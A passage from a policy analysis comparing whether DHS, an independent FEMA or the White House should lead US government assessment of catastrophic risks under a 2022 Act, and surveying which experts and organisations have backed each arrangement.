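This arrangement suits the department's strengths reasonably well. DHS has shown that it can commission a good assessment, and FEMA knows how to run exercises. It would also cost little and spare the Secretary arguments with other departments that the Secretary would probably lose.

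Its weakness is that nobody would have to use the results. The White House must revise its register at least every four years, so it could publish two or more editions between DHS assessments. The DHS material on AI would soon be out of date, and White House analysts might stop consulting it. The annex still has no deadline, so the exercise might never take place.

A short presidential order could fix part of this. It could require the adviser to use the DHS assessment in the register and to explain in writing why the register leaves out any threat that DHS considers serious. It could also set a date for the annex. DHS would then have some influence on the ranking without having to lead it.

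### The work under an independent FEMA

An independent FEMA could take over the assessment, the relief plans and the exercises, making one official responsible for all three. For this to happen, Congress would have to pass the bill that takes FEMA out of DHS and amend the 2022 Act to end the Secretary's share of the duty.

Cabinet rank would give the administrator more standing, but the agency could still use its strongest powers only after a disaster declaration. It would also have to borrow analysts from CISA to study how failures spread through infrastructure.

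The greatest danger is that hurricanes would displace long-term work. In a bad season, an administrator would rightly move people from long-term studies to current disasters. Congress could reduce the danger by funding a separate team that FEMA is not allowed to send to disasters. But a team that never deployed might have little influence in an agency that values field experience. It would also struggle to interest disaster managers in preventing an AI accident or a war abroad.

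### Who has backed what

Few groups have publicly chosen among these arrangements. Warrick and Durkovich come closest to supporting DHS as sole leader, since they argued in 2020 that it should lead against nonmilitary threats in general. Tina Gabbrielli, a former DHS risk chief, suggested that the Secretary could be the nation's chief risk officer.

A White House lead has broader support. Portman and Peters proposed one in 2022, and the Federation of American Scientists backed their plan for an interagency group. Part of the Federation's argument was that COVID-19 had cost the United States more than $16 trillion, while the White House had asked for $65 billion to help prevent the next pandemic. By those figures, the $65 billion would be worth spending even if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by only half a percentage point. The Atlantic Council's article recommends putting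 the national security adviser in charge of biodefense, with more staff, but it does not discuss other catastrophic risks.

Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress, urged their successors to pass the 2022 Act. They wanted the government to assess a wider range of catastrophic risks and develop practical ways to reduce them. If DHS only assessed risks and ran exercises, it would meet the first goal but not the second. Supporters of an independent FEMA argue mainly about disaster relief.

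Global Shield works on global catastrophic risk, so its view would carry particular weight. The charity Founders Pledge helped launch it with a $550,000 grant, and in September 2024 Global Shield held a policy summit on the subject, which members of Congress attended. In Senate testimony in May 2025, Global Shield's executive director, Brown, cited the 2022 Act as evidence that Congress takes these risks seriously. He asked for senior leaders and more resources for the Defense Production Act committee, but he did not propose an office to coordinate catastrophic-risk work as a whole.
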